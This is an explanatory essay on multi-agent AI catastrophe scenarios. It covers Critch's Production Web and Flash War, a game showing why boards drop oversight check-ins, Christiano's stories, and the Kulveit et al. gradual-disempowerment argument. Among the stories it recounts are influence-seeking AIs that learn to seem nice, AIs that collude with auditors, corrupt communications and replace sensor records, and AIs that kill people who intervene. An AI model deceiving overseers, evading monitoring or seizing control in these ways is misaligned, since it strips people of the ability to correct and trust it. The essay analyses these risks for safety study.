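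The decisive failure here is granting political rights to machines that factories can produce in any number. Critch and Tsimerman attribute this to people liking the robots and finding the moral arguments persuasive. They assume that no legislature would first limit the number of robot voters or reserve some farmland for food. The label "unintentional" fits the starvation better than it fits an earlier episode in which machines kill violent human protesters as pests.

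### A flash economy

The fourth version of the Production Web takes just over a year. A company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and gives away software for automated bargaining to get people to use it. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, programs that arrange deals between businesses and collect a share of the profits. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Some DAOs leak true information on anonymous news sites when it helps them, and by day 150 the DAOs have agreements with almost every major company.

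One DAO builds free houses, starting at 10,000 a day and reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the year. It gives homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't campaign against it when house prices fall. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to give up its weapons, using armed drones to intimidate some of the leaders. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory produces five more a day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become almost 280,000 within a week.

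Governments fail in this version because events move fast and look like good news. Critch contrasts the DAOs, whose free houses make almost everyone happy, with a pandemic, which officials recognise as a threat. But he assumes that by day 90 the programs can predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably, and this assumption makes it hardly surprising that the institutions lose.

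The story, in which drones threaten heads of state, is close to the takeover story, except that it involves several systems. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* includes both the Production Web and "Flash economy", Critch's name for the fast version, among seven prominent takeover scenarios. It defines a takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future, which any number of systems could do. Critch accepts that a single system could cover the planet with factories, but he thinks this might be more likely with several, because competition favours whoever produces faster.

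### Why no board stops

No board of directors in these stories wants the ending, but an invented game with two firms illustrates how boards could bring it about anyway. Each firm has an automated chief executive, and its board holds slow, regular check-ins to make sure the executive is still doing what the board wants. The numbers are also invented and represent how well each board thinks its own firm does.

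If both boards keep their check-ins, each firm scores 3. If only one board drops them, its firm scores 4 by taking business from the slower firm, which scores 1. If both drop them, neither firm gains an advantage and both have less control over their machines, so each scores 2. Each pair in the table lists Firm A's score first and Firm B's second.

| | Firm B keeps check-ins | Firm B drops check-ins |
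|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A drops check-ins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Firm A's board can decide without knowing what Firm B will do. If B keeps its check-ins, A scores 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A scores 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. A does better by dropping them in either case, and so does B. Both boards therefore drop their check-ins and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

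Swapping the two firms, or replacing one with a newcomer, wouldn't change the outcome, because any firm in either position faces the same choices and scores. The outcome is therefore agent-agnostic. For it to be robust as well, the game needs an assumption about what happens to a firm that does badly. Suppose a cautious board keeps its check-ins regardless and scores 1. If its investors then replace the board, or the firm goes bankrupt and a less cautious one takes over its customers, the check-ins disappear anyway, and competition acts as a control loop that undoes the board's caution.

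An enforceable agreement changes the result. Suppose an inspector takes 2 points from any firm that drops its check-ins. If one firm drops them while the other keeps them, it scores 2, but it would have scored 3 by keeping them. If both drop them, each scores 0, but either could have scored 1 by keeping its own. Keeping the check-ins is now the better choice whatever the other firm does. Any penalty of more than 1 point would be enough, but a promise without a penalty would not, since each board could still gain a point by breaking it.

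Firms that compete year after year may manage without an inspector. Each board can threaten to drop its check-ins for good if the other ever does. A firm that cheats then gains 1 point in the first year and loses 1 point in every later year, so it gains nothing overall by cheating if its board values each year's result at least half as much as the previous year's. This works only if each board can see what the other is doing, which is harder with a thousand firms than with two. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also cause legal trouble, because it can look like a cartel.

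The more severely real markets punish caution, the more closely they resemble this game. One reviewer called Critch's post one of the most important ever written on the subject, but doubted that so much of the economy would always make the most efficient change. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. If loyal customers raised the cautious firm's score in the game from 1 to 2.5, it would no longer gain by copying a competitor that had dropped its check-ins. The market could then settle with one cautious firm and one fast one. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could answer most such objections, but Critch's stories don't include that work.

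### Flash wars

Military deterrence is another process that Critch considers agent-agnostic. In his Flash War stories, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In the first story, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the second, each country has a team of people watching the system, under public orders to retaliate. A malfunction gives one team false information, and everyone dies. In both stories, each country answers the threat of destruction with the same threat, whether people or machines make the final decision.

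Critch agrees that these wars can be called accidents and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. He adds that a false alarm can be so deadly only because the countries distrust each other, have no way to calm a crisis, and have prepared to destroy each other. The same war can be both an accident and the result of a harmful RAAP, and engineers can improve the detectors while diplomats try to reduce the distrust.

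In both stories, institutions fail before anything breaks, when the governments commit to retaliating against a perceived attack. Critch explains that each government hopes the threat will prevent an attack. But in the second story he also assumes that people will obey the order to retaliate. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An automatic system might have passed the warning on. The two stories are less alike than Critch suggests, because a person in the process sometimes changes the outcome.

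He does think speed matters, because a slow war gives people more chances to propose peace. But he also imagines a slow war in which both sides reluctantly keep building killer robots until nobody is left.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a related war that doesn't require a malfunction. Automated industry has made countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose by fighting. Fleets of millions of drones guard the borders, and political leaders show toughness in negotiations by programming stricter "red lines" into them. One fleet responds too violently to a small violation, its response crosses a more serious line on the other side, and the fighting spreads. The leaders want to call it off, but that is difficult and makes them look weak to their citizens. The Flash War stories don't include this political reason for not intervening. Critch and Tsimerman class the war as intentional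 because the states meant to kill people, though none intended the deaths of almost everybody.

### Changing the agents or the rules

Critch explains the disaster in two complementary ways, by its agents and by competition, which suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving all the companies in the Production Web a strong preference against pushing humans aside, while the second suggests reducing the pressure to produce and introducing more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He says people still need to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a particular industry.

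In the two-firm game, the first remedy would require both boards to dislike losing control of their machines so much that dropping the check-ins no longer appeals to them. If only one board felt this way, it would score 1. The inspector's penalty is an example of the second remedy, and it works on boards that care only about their scores.

A process that continues regardless of who takes part can also protect people. Critch mentions high-reliability organisations, a sociologist's term for bodies such as air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their routines for catching mistakes keep working as the staff change. He also endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for regulatory markets, in which competition among regulators would help regulation keep up with technology. If regulators attracted clients by being lenient, such a market could go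 wrong in the same way as the third version of the Production Web. A government would therefore have to judge the regulators by their results.

Critch and Russell offer food safety as a precedent. Small amounts of lead in food gradually damage mental health, but no customer can detect the lead in one meal or trace an illness back to it. Customers therefore can't reward careful producers, and careless ones might undercut them. Regulators solve this by testing food and requiring shops to keep legible records. Every producer has to meet the same standard, so the careful ones don't lose business by meeting it.

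## Would it be enough to align each AI system with its owner?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, objected to the Production Web story in the comments on Critch's 2021 post. He argued that the companies have human owners who need food and water, so an AI system that did what those owners wanted would presumably not use up either. He suspected that the story depends on a hidden failure of single-single alignment, in which each company's AI is already failing the people it works for. Critch answered that boards would knowingly give up some control of their AI to keep pace with their competitors.

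The disagreement was partly about what researchers should work on. Critch thought a newcomer could do more good by studying how companies and countries might reach agreements, because technology companies would pay for alignment research anyway. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment, that a research field is hard to expand quickly, and that customers may be content with systems that only appear to do a good job.

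### Where do the profits go?

Christiano accepted that competition would make companies produce and invest a great deal, but he denied that this determines what happens to the proceeds. People who buy shares in a steel company expect dividends they can spend and the power to vote out a chief executive who does badly. An automated company that respected these wishes could still trade with other automated companies and make steel as efficiently as any of them. Its shareholders would spend their dividends on whatever they wanted, which would include drinking water if it ran short. Christiano found no explanation for how a company in the story loses control of its resources and can no longer pay its owners.

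He also asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not tell the baffled board what was going on, since it would want human help in preventing an outcome that was bad for its owners.

Another commenter objected that companies usually try to raise their share price, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live. This is a fair criticism of companies, but it supports Christiano's diagnosis, because an AI system that harmed its owner to make his shares more valuable would not be serving the purpose he wanted them for.

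People who own no shares have more to worry about. Dividends don't help a family without savings or a job, and a perfectly obedient company would help that family only if its owners or the tax authorities required it to. Even owners have little protection in the scenario where robots can vote, because the robots' creators receive only small dividends.

### Boards that choose speed

Critch's answer begins with an automated chief executive that is well aligned, though not perfectly, and a board that drops its check-ins to save time, as in the two-firm game. The system may warn the board that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Critch imagines the board replying, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. The directors eventually have reason to ask what is happening, but by then they no longer hold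 the meetings where the system could have told them.

Christiano considered such a system, which keeps its owner content with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants, a standard case of misalignment. He would expect it if alignment research made no progress at all. He compared the system to a person who takes your belongings and won't give them back, and argued that such a person is not on your side if you can prevent this only by checking on him every day.

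A third participant suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different check-ins. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was nearly aligned to begin with, and the board skipped an easy precaution. If the correction takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, it was badly misaligned and the check-ins were hiding the problem. The participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become harder as AI grows more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

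### Almost aligned

Critch thinks of alignment as a quantity and objected to treating it as something a system either has or lacks. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. The number 0.9999 raised to the power 1,000,000 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, whereas 1 raised to the same power is still 1.

The calculation is correct, but it applies only when each loss compounds the earlier ones and nobody repairs the damage. If an instruction passes through a million automated departments in sequence, and each preserves 99.99 per cent of what reaches it, almost nothing survives without repairs. If somebody checks the instruction against the original after every thousand departments and restores it, the figure never falls below about 90 per cent. If the departments instead work side by side on separate tasks of equal importance, the company still gets 99.99 per cent of what it wanted. Critch considered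 whether AI systems close enough to aligned would correct their own remaining faults, but he doubted that many systems would be close enough.

One commenter proposed a case in which small faults do combine badly. Two almost aligned AI systems each give nine-tenths of their weight to human values and one-tenth to controlling resources. Their interaction has only one Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In that equilibrium, they fight over resources until the Earth is uninhabitable and everyone dies.

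This is hard to bring about with only two systems. Suppose human values and resources are both measured from 0 to 1, and each of two identical systems chooses once between restraint and grabbing. Grabbing gains a system at most one unit of resources, which is worth 0.1 to it, while a unit of human values is worth 0.9. The system will therefore hold back if grabbing would lower human values by more than 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. If mutual grabbing is the only equilibrium, two systems can destroy at most two-ninths of what people value, and destroying all of it takes at least nine systems. Two systems might still destroy all of it if they escalated in many small steps, each of which seemed worthwhile. Small faults are therefore most dangerous when there are many actors or many rounds, as in Critch's stories.

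### Christiano's own disasters

Christiano agrees with Critch that a catastrophe need not start with one machine seizing power. Two years before the exchange, in *What failure looks like* (2019), he had described a slow decline and a sudden breakdown in a world of many AI systems. He considered these the most important problems that would follow if researchers failed to make AI try to do what its operators intend.

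The slow decline happens because machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, since it tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well. It is easier to learn what will persuade someone to vote for a candidate than what will help them decide whether they should. A police force with powerful AI could reduce reported crime by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Investors could own increasingly profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was having an effect. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measurements, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to repair. Many would sense that something was wrong, but there might never be a moment when everyone agreed on it.

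The sudden breakdown comes from systems that seek influence. Such a system does well in training because that is a good way to be trusted with more. Testing whether systems seem nice doesn't remove the problem, since an influence-seeking system will learn to seem nice. These systems behave usefully while they depend on human institutions. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some of them stop cooperating, which worsens the crisis and sets off further failures. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it.

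The breakdown depends almost entirely on machines with aims of their own. The decline depends on misalignment too, because the police software pursues low complaint figures rather than the safety citizens want. But part of the decline could happen with obedient software, for example if a police chief whose career depends on the complaint figures ordered it to reduce them by any means. Christiano notes that existing institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure.

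The researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies take over the world in his scenarios. He argued that any effective army would by that stage consist of robots, so people who came into conflict with AI could not defeat it militarily.

Christiano told a more detailed story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he posted after reading Critch's. It was not his main forecast, since alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he expected, while society handles AI more competently. In the story, automated factories make parts for other automated factories, and people can no longer judge a design by looking at it, so they judge it by its results. In one early mistake, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that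 doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while they corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

People sensibly respond by penalising the AIs when fraud is discovered later, and by adding auditors, cameras and satellites so that no problem goes unnoticed. Life gets better for years. But the AIs have learned to avoid anything that would lead to a bad report, and they now build and run the equipment that produces the reports. Eventually they destroy sensors, seize data centres, replace the records with ones that will always show good results, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

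Competition matters in this story, because a country that shut down its machines alone would become militarily irrelevant, but it does not explain why the machines turn on people. Christiano wrote in the comments that every machine in the story is misaligned, since each looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight. None of them is trying to help people and failing because of the others. For example, he wrote that aligned watchdog programs would explain the danger to people as well as they could, whereas the story's watchdogs alarm or reassure people depending on what those people asked for.

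In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about a world with many AI systems, Christiano explains why people might find such a world hard to follow. The systems are fast and numerous, and each has seen far more data about its own field than any human. Today a person who puts an AI system to work often has to understand the job quite well, but AI can take over that part too.

Rohin Shah found Christiano's 2021 story quite similar to Critch's. He thought each needs both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that removing either would make the story much less plausible. If he is right, either alignment or coordination would be enough to prevent these disasters. The stories differ in whether human oversight works. In Critch's, less competition would let people keep checking their machines. In Christiano's, people check thoroughly for years and still lose control,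 because the checks come to depend on machines that optimize only for what the checks show.

### Asking the machines for help

If boards fail because they cannot agree, aligned AI might help them reach an agreement. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, made this point in reply to Critch. Once each system serves its owner well, owners can tell their systems to design AI that cooperates better. The systems would also have a reason to change themselves if they assigned even a small probability to their rivals doing the same. Kosoy thought more research was needed, but she found it plausible that solving single-single alignment would largely solve cooperation.

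The two boards' systems might draft a promise that each firm will keep its check-ins only while the other does, and a way for each to verify what the other is doing. A firm risks little by offering this promise, because it is bound only if its rival accepts. Another commenter asked why automated chief executives wouldn't independently propose such schemes to their boards and then negotiate with one another. Antitrust law could still prevent this, and someone has to ask for the scheme or listen to a proposal for it before the check-ins stop.

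Critch expected companies to put AI to work too early for this, once it was reliable enough to give their own stakeholders an advantage but before it was reliable enough for a cooperative world economy that keeps humans alive. He wanted researchers to invent tools for cooperation in advance, and mentioned smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) as an early example. Shulman was sceptical of such technical work because he thought aligned AI could do it later, and that people faced more important coordination problems while they were still developing AI.

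Shulman argued that if AI systems are aligned well enough not to lie about the coming extermination of humanity, the advisers of the American and Chinese leaders will warn them that unregulated AI could kill everyone, including them. Those leaders have the means to respond. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Major powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than extinction. They are also few enough to bargain with one another, and rich enough to accept slower growth while staying ahead of smaller countries. He compared their position to mutual nuclear deterrence, which has kept them from destroying one another, and contrasted it with climate change, where a country that acts mostly benefits others.

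He acknowledged that his argument could fail if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers before those powers could stop them. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at 3 per cent at most. Both figures are personal guesses, which Critch said had fallen over the previous three years.

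An AI that sincerely tries to serve its owner can still give bad advice. One commenter described a version of Critch's Flash War in which each country's AI sincerely tries to serve its leaders but is bad at military bargaining. It persuades them that a policy of automatic retaliation is safe, and the war begins as it does in Critch's story. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should not be terrible at predicting such a disaster. The commenter was less sure that leaders would know which of their systems were competent, since they may trust a system with military bargaining because it excels at many other tasks. Better alignment wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake, though better testing might.

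### Can people copy a ruthless strategy?

Christiano's confidence that aligned AI could keep up with its rivals rests on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a game theory argument, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow it as if she had moved second, because an extra mark is never a disadvantage. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

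Christiano assumes that something similar holds for influence over the future. If a misaligned AI has a good plan for acquiring power, people with aligned AI and similar resources can use a corresponding plan to gain flexible influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. Ruthless systems would then have no special advantage. He treats this as an assumption to investigate and is interested in how it could fail.

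Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, describes one of them in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, using a game that both players can lose. Player A values its own win at 3, player B's win at 2, and a loss for both at 0. Player B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, but B's button gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

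At its turn, B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so it will press. A therefore expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering. A surrenders, even though it moves first and has the same button. It can't gain by being as reckless as B because, unlike B, it cares about the disaster.

The result depends on how much A would have left after losing. A would press the button if it valued B's victory at less than 1.8, and it certainly would if B's victory meant A's extinction. So Dai's game is a better fit for a threat that leaves people something worth keeping than for the endings of Critch's stories. In both cases, some strategies may also be too complicated for any human to understand, and an aligned AI that acts only on plans its owner understands and approves couldn't copy them.

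### The cost of human ends

Critch fears that organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources will outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano thought this would happen too slowly to matter. A simple calculation shows what each of them must assume.

Suppose a company earns 10 per cent a year on its capital. It spends a fraction *s* of those returns on human ends and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 10% × (1 − *s*). A rival that spends nothing on human ends grows at 10 per cent. If growth compounds continuously, the rival's size relative to the company's grows by a factor of *e*^(0.1*st*) over *t* years, where *e* is about 2.718. Over a century this factor is *e*^(10*s*).

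| Share of returns spent on human ends (*s*) | Rival's relative gain in a century | Company's final share of their combined capital, if they start equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times | 48% |
| 5% | 1.6 times | 38% |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 50% | 148 times | 0.7% |

Christiano's argument requires *s* to be small. For example, he estimated that if the average investor saves 99 per cent of their income and someone else saves only 95 per cent, the second person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. On the model used here, it would fall by only about 31 per cent, which makes his point slightly stronger.

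Even a large initial cost would do little harm if it stayed fixed. Suppose the company begins by spending half its returns on keeping people well fed and housed, and never spends more than that initial amount. As the company grows, this fixed cost takes up a shrinking share of its returns. After a century, the rival has gained on the company by a factor of only about 2, compared with 148 if the company had kept spending half its returns. It is as if the company had put half its capital into a fund for people at the start and reinvested everything else. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run.

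Critch therefore needs a cost that stays in proportion to the company's size. Supervision could be one, because if waiting for human decisions halves a company's growth, that is equivalent to setting *s* at 50 per cent, and the effect doesn't fade as the company gets richer. He was mainly worried about the early years of advanced AI, when growth might be very fast. With returns of 100 per cent a year, the 148-fold gap would open in ten years instead of a hundred.

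But the burden of supervision depends on how much supervision the AI needs. *s* would be small for an AI that reliably pursued its owner's wishes, since it could work for months without a meeting, and large for one that drifted whenever nobody was watching. Christiano would call that drift a failure of single-single alignment, so on his view the danger Critch attributes to competition comes mostly from AIs that are poorly aligned with their owners.

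A company that falls behind to 0.7 per cent of a vastly larger economy can still feed its shareholders, provided that it keeps its property and can buy food. Richer rivals might take its property by force, and Christiano named war and insecure property rights as the most obvious ways such competition could do harm. They might also outbid it for farmland. Taxes counteract the loss of share, since they usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the gaps in his example. If countries cut taxes to attract automated companies, that protection would shrink, though he expected this to happen even more slowly.

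Critch then described how ruthless practices might spread without anyone choosing them outright. In his example, two cultures want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group devoted to efficient business becomes influential and makes its country more productive. The other country feels threatened and encourages a similar group. Each change is too small to prompt talks between the leaders. He added Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate better than mixed ones, so the parts of each society that care only about production might work together more easily than the societies as a whole.

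Christiano asked for a concrete example and tried to construct one. American and Chinese makers of some product might share what they know and grow faster than other industries. But an American company that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would eliminate the generous company. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both would gain. But companies that care about people could make the same deal, so it would give ruthless companies no advantage. This is the weakest part of Critch's case, and the thread ended without a better example.

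### What the exchange leaves open

Critch eventually agreed to call the companies in his story misaligned, though he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned". The Production Web is therefore about owners who accept misaligned systems because they fear losing business to competitors who have done the same, not about aligned systems that kill their owners. Aligning each system with its owner would very probably prevent the disaster in the story, as long as owners could do this without falling far behind their competitors.

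Whether they could depends on costs that nobody in the thread had measured. Evidence on what companies gain by removing human approval, and on whether that gain grows as their AI improves, would help show how large *s* is. Testing the argument about advisers would require evidence on whether AI systems volunteer unwelcome news to their users, and whether the users act on it.

Christiano regarded misalignment as one of the worst dangers but as a minority of all the ways in which humanity could fall short of its potential. In a podcast interview (Filan and Christiano, 2021), he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, and that if people failed at it completely, the loss would be close to 100 per cent. These figures imply that the chance of complete failure is about one in five at most. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025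 that societies could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did what its user wanted.

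## How could economies, cultures and states stop serving people?

A government that wants an army has to feed soldiers, and a carmaker has to pay people to build its cars. Needs like these give institutions a reason to look after people even when nobody in charge is especially kind. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could gradually remove those needs, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

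### Six claims

The argument rests on a distinction between two ways in which people keep institutions on their side. Explicit alignment is steering by deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the institutions' need for human work and cooperation. In outline, Kulveit and colleagues claim that:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
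2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by their choices, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
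5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. Bus drivers can bargain over their pay because the buses stop running when they strike. If the buses drove themselves, the drivers could still make demands, but the company would have little reason to meet them. Kulveit and colleagues think people tend to overlook implicit alignment because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, nobody can test the second and third claims directly.

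The fourth claim is why obedient AI might not help. A gambling company makes much of its money from people who can't stop. Its human designers already know some ways to keep them playing, and an AI that obeyed the company and tried thousands of different messages a day would find more.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence over a system shrinks, though their lives may be getting better. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need from the system.

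### The economy

People influence an economy as workers and as customers. Most people spend what they earn, so losing a job reduces their influence in both roles. A coffee drinker who loses her job to a machine can no longer threaten to resign, and she has less influence over coffee growers because she has less to spend.

Employers face the same pressure to automate as the companies in Critch's stories. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News, October 2026) gives the example of a hammer maker who likes his workers but has to replace them or close once a competitor's robots make hammers more cheaply.

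Kulveit and colleagues describe further incentives to adopt AI. A company can copy a program in minutes, but training a person takes years. Employers also have to obey rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll tax, while few comparable rules apply to software. Expecting jobs to be automated can also encourage firms to automate them. If students think machines will be doing accountancy by the time they qualify, fewer will study it, and firms that can't find young accountants will have another reason to buy the software.

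Wages need not fall steadily during this process. Kulveit and colleagues include a modelled path on which they rise at first and then collapse. As an invented example, suppose the paperwork for selling a house has ten steps, each taking a clerk one hour, and clients pay 200 for the whole job. An hour of a clerk's time is then worth at most 20. If software can do nine of the steps for a total of 20, a clerk can finish a sale in one hour, and that hour is worth up to 180. Competition between firms would lower the price for clients, but the clerk's pay could still rise well above 20. Once the software can also do the tenth step for 2, no firm will pay a clerk more than 2 for that hour.

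On a path like this, a pay rise would be poor evidence that a job was safe. Wages would rise only while machines couldn't do some steps of the work, and would collapse once machines could do them all. Economists who expect people to keep a few valuable tasks indefinitely, for instance because customers insist on a human nurse or priest, can accept that wages would rise but reject the collapse.

People could experience relative disempowerment even as they grow richer. If output grew a hundredfold while the share that people buy or direct fell from 100 to 5 per cent, they would have five times as much as before. But the other 95 per cent would go to buyers such as automated companies ordering parts from one another, and people would have little influence over what the economy produced.

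Absolute disempowerment needs a further step, in which those buyers outbid people for land, energy and other things people need to live. A standard objection is that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything. This makes it likely that people could earn something, but it doesn't guarantee that they could earn enough. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour of surgery is worth more to her than an hour of typing. Similarly, people might always find some work that machines were too busy to do. But the clerk, who can still find work if he accepts less than 2 an hour, will go hungry if a day's food costs 50. He would then depend on savings, property or someone else's generosity.

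### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, customs, art and ideologies. People steer it explicitly when they buy a book, leave a church or decide what to teach their children. They also influence it implicitly, because ideas have always survived only if people remembered and repeated them. An idea that kills off the people who hold it therefore disappears eventually. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members had to be celibate, numbered thousands in nineteenth-century America and have almost died out.

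This kind of selection protects people only weakly. A custom can harm the people who follow it and still survive if enough of them are left to pass it on, which is how foot-binding lasted for centuries in China although it crippled women. Kulveit and colleagues therefore claim only that culture has been roughly aligned with people.

Printing and broadcasting spread ideas faster, but the ideas still needed people, since a book has no effect until somebody reads it. AI systems can do the writing, reading, answering and recommending themselves. If programs run many of the accounts on a discussion site and adjust their posts to attract replies, a slogan can spread because other programs reply to it, regardless of whether it helps or harms anyone who believes it. Ideas could also change much faster than they do now, because programs can exchange thousands of variations in the time a person takes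 to read one.

People have their own reasons to let this happen. An AI companion is available at any hour, will continue a conversation for as long as the user likes, and costs less than an evening out. A film made for one viewer's taste may please her more than anything in the cinema. People also learned to distrust advertisements over generations, but they have had almost no time to learn how much to trust a charming program that remembers their birthday.

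Relative disempowerment could leave people with less influence over culture even as they enjoyed it more than ever. They would have plenty of good music and conversation, but most of the arguments that shaped public life would take place between machines, too fast for any human to follow. Under absolute disempowerment, culture would harm people, for example by persuading them to give up property or rights they needed, and nothing would correct it.

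This is the most speculative part of the argument. Programs that exchange slogans use electricity and computing power, which somebody has to pay for. As long as the people paying want something from the programs, they can switch off any that aren't useful to them. Culture could therefore become independent of human hosts only after AI systems, or companies that no longer answered to people, had their own money. This makes the claim about culture depend on the claim about the economy. A culture that harms people can arise much sooner, because a company can profit from programs that harm their users.

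### States

A state needs people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out its orders, which gives them some power over it. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the plotters, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can resist more quietly by delaying an order, leaking it, or applying a harsh rule gently. Elections depend on the same cooperation. A president who has lost one leaves office partly because soldiers and civil servants would stop obeying if he stayed.

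Governments have reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI even if they don't want to oppress anyone, and voters could support every step. An automated tax office could be cheaper and make fewer mistakes. An army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, so each country has to consider what its rivals are doing.

An example with invented figures shows what would happen to the taxes. The government takes a flat 30 per cent of all income, whether it comes from work or from owning capital such as machines, buildings and shares. In the first economy, people do most of the work. In the second, machines have tripled output, and wages are only 5 per cent of it.

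| | Mostly human work | Mostly machine work |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax on capital | 12 | 85.5 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

Automation triples the government's revenue, from 30 to 90, but cuts the amount that comes from wages by three-quarters, from 18 to 4.5. A general strike in the first economy would cost the government 18 at once, and soon much of the other 12, because machines there need operators. A general strike in the second economy would cost the government 4.5 of its 90.

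After tax, workers keep 42 in the first economy and 10.5 in the second, so automation has cost them 31.5. The treasury has gained 60, so the government could repay the workers' whole loss and have 28.5 left over. The illustration therefore shows how a government could stop needing workers' money, but not that workers would become poor.

It also leaves out who owns the machines. If citizens held them in equal shares, or through pension funds, most of the 85.5 would come from citizens too, and the government would have to worry about annoying them. But a shareholder has less leverage over the state than a worker, who can withdraw her labour. If a shareholder sells in protest, the machines keep running for the buyer. Kulveit and colleagues discuss an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, whose title states his view. One reason to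 agree is that an owner who can't judge what her machines are doing has to rely on other machines to monitor them, and her ownership protects her only as far as the courts enforce it.

Raising the tax on wages wouldn't restore the workers' importance. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the case for a new tax on AI, and they give a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labour, as a share of national output:

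(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs the size of the taxable labour base. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum revenue from taxing labour is about 46 per cent of output when wages make up 60 per cent of income, and about 4.9 per cent when they make up 5 per cent. A modern state could not fund itself on 4.9 per cent of output, so it would have to tax something else.

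Relative disempowerment by a state might be comfortable. Public services could improve while laws became so long and complex that citizens needed an AI to tell them what the laws required. In absolute disempowerment, the state would no longer protect citizens' lives or property when this was inconvenient, and citizens would be unable to force it to.

### Are oil states a fair comparison?

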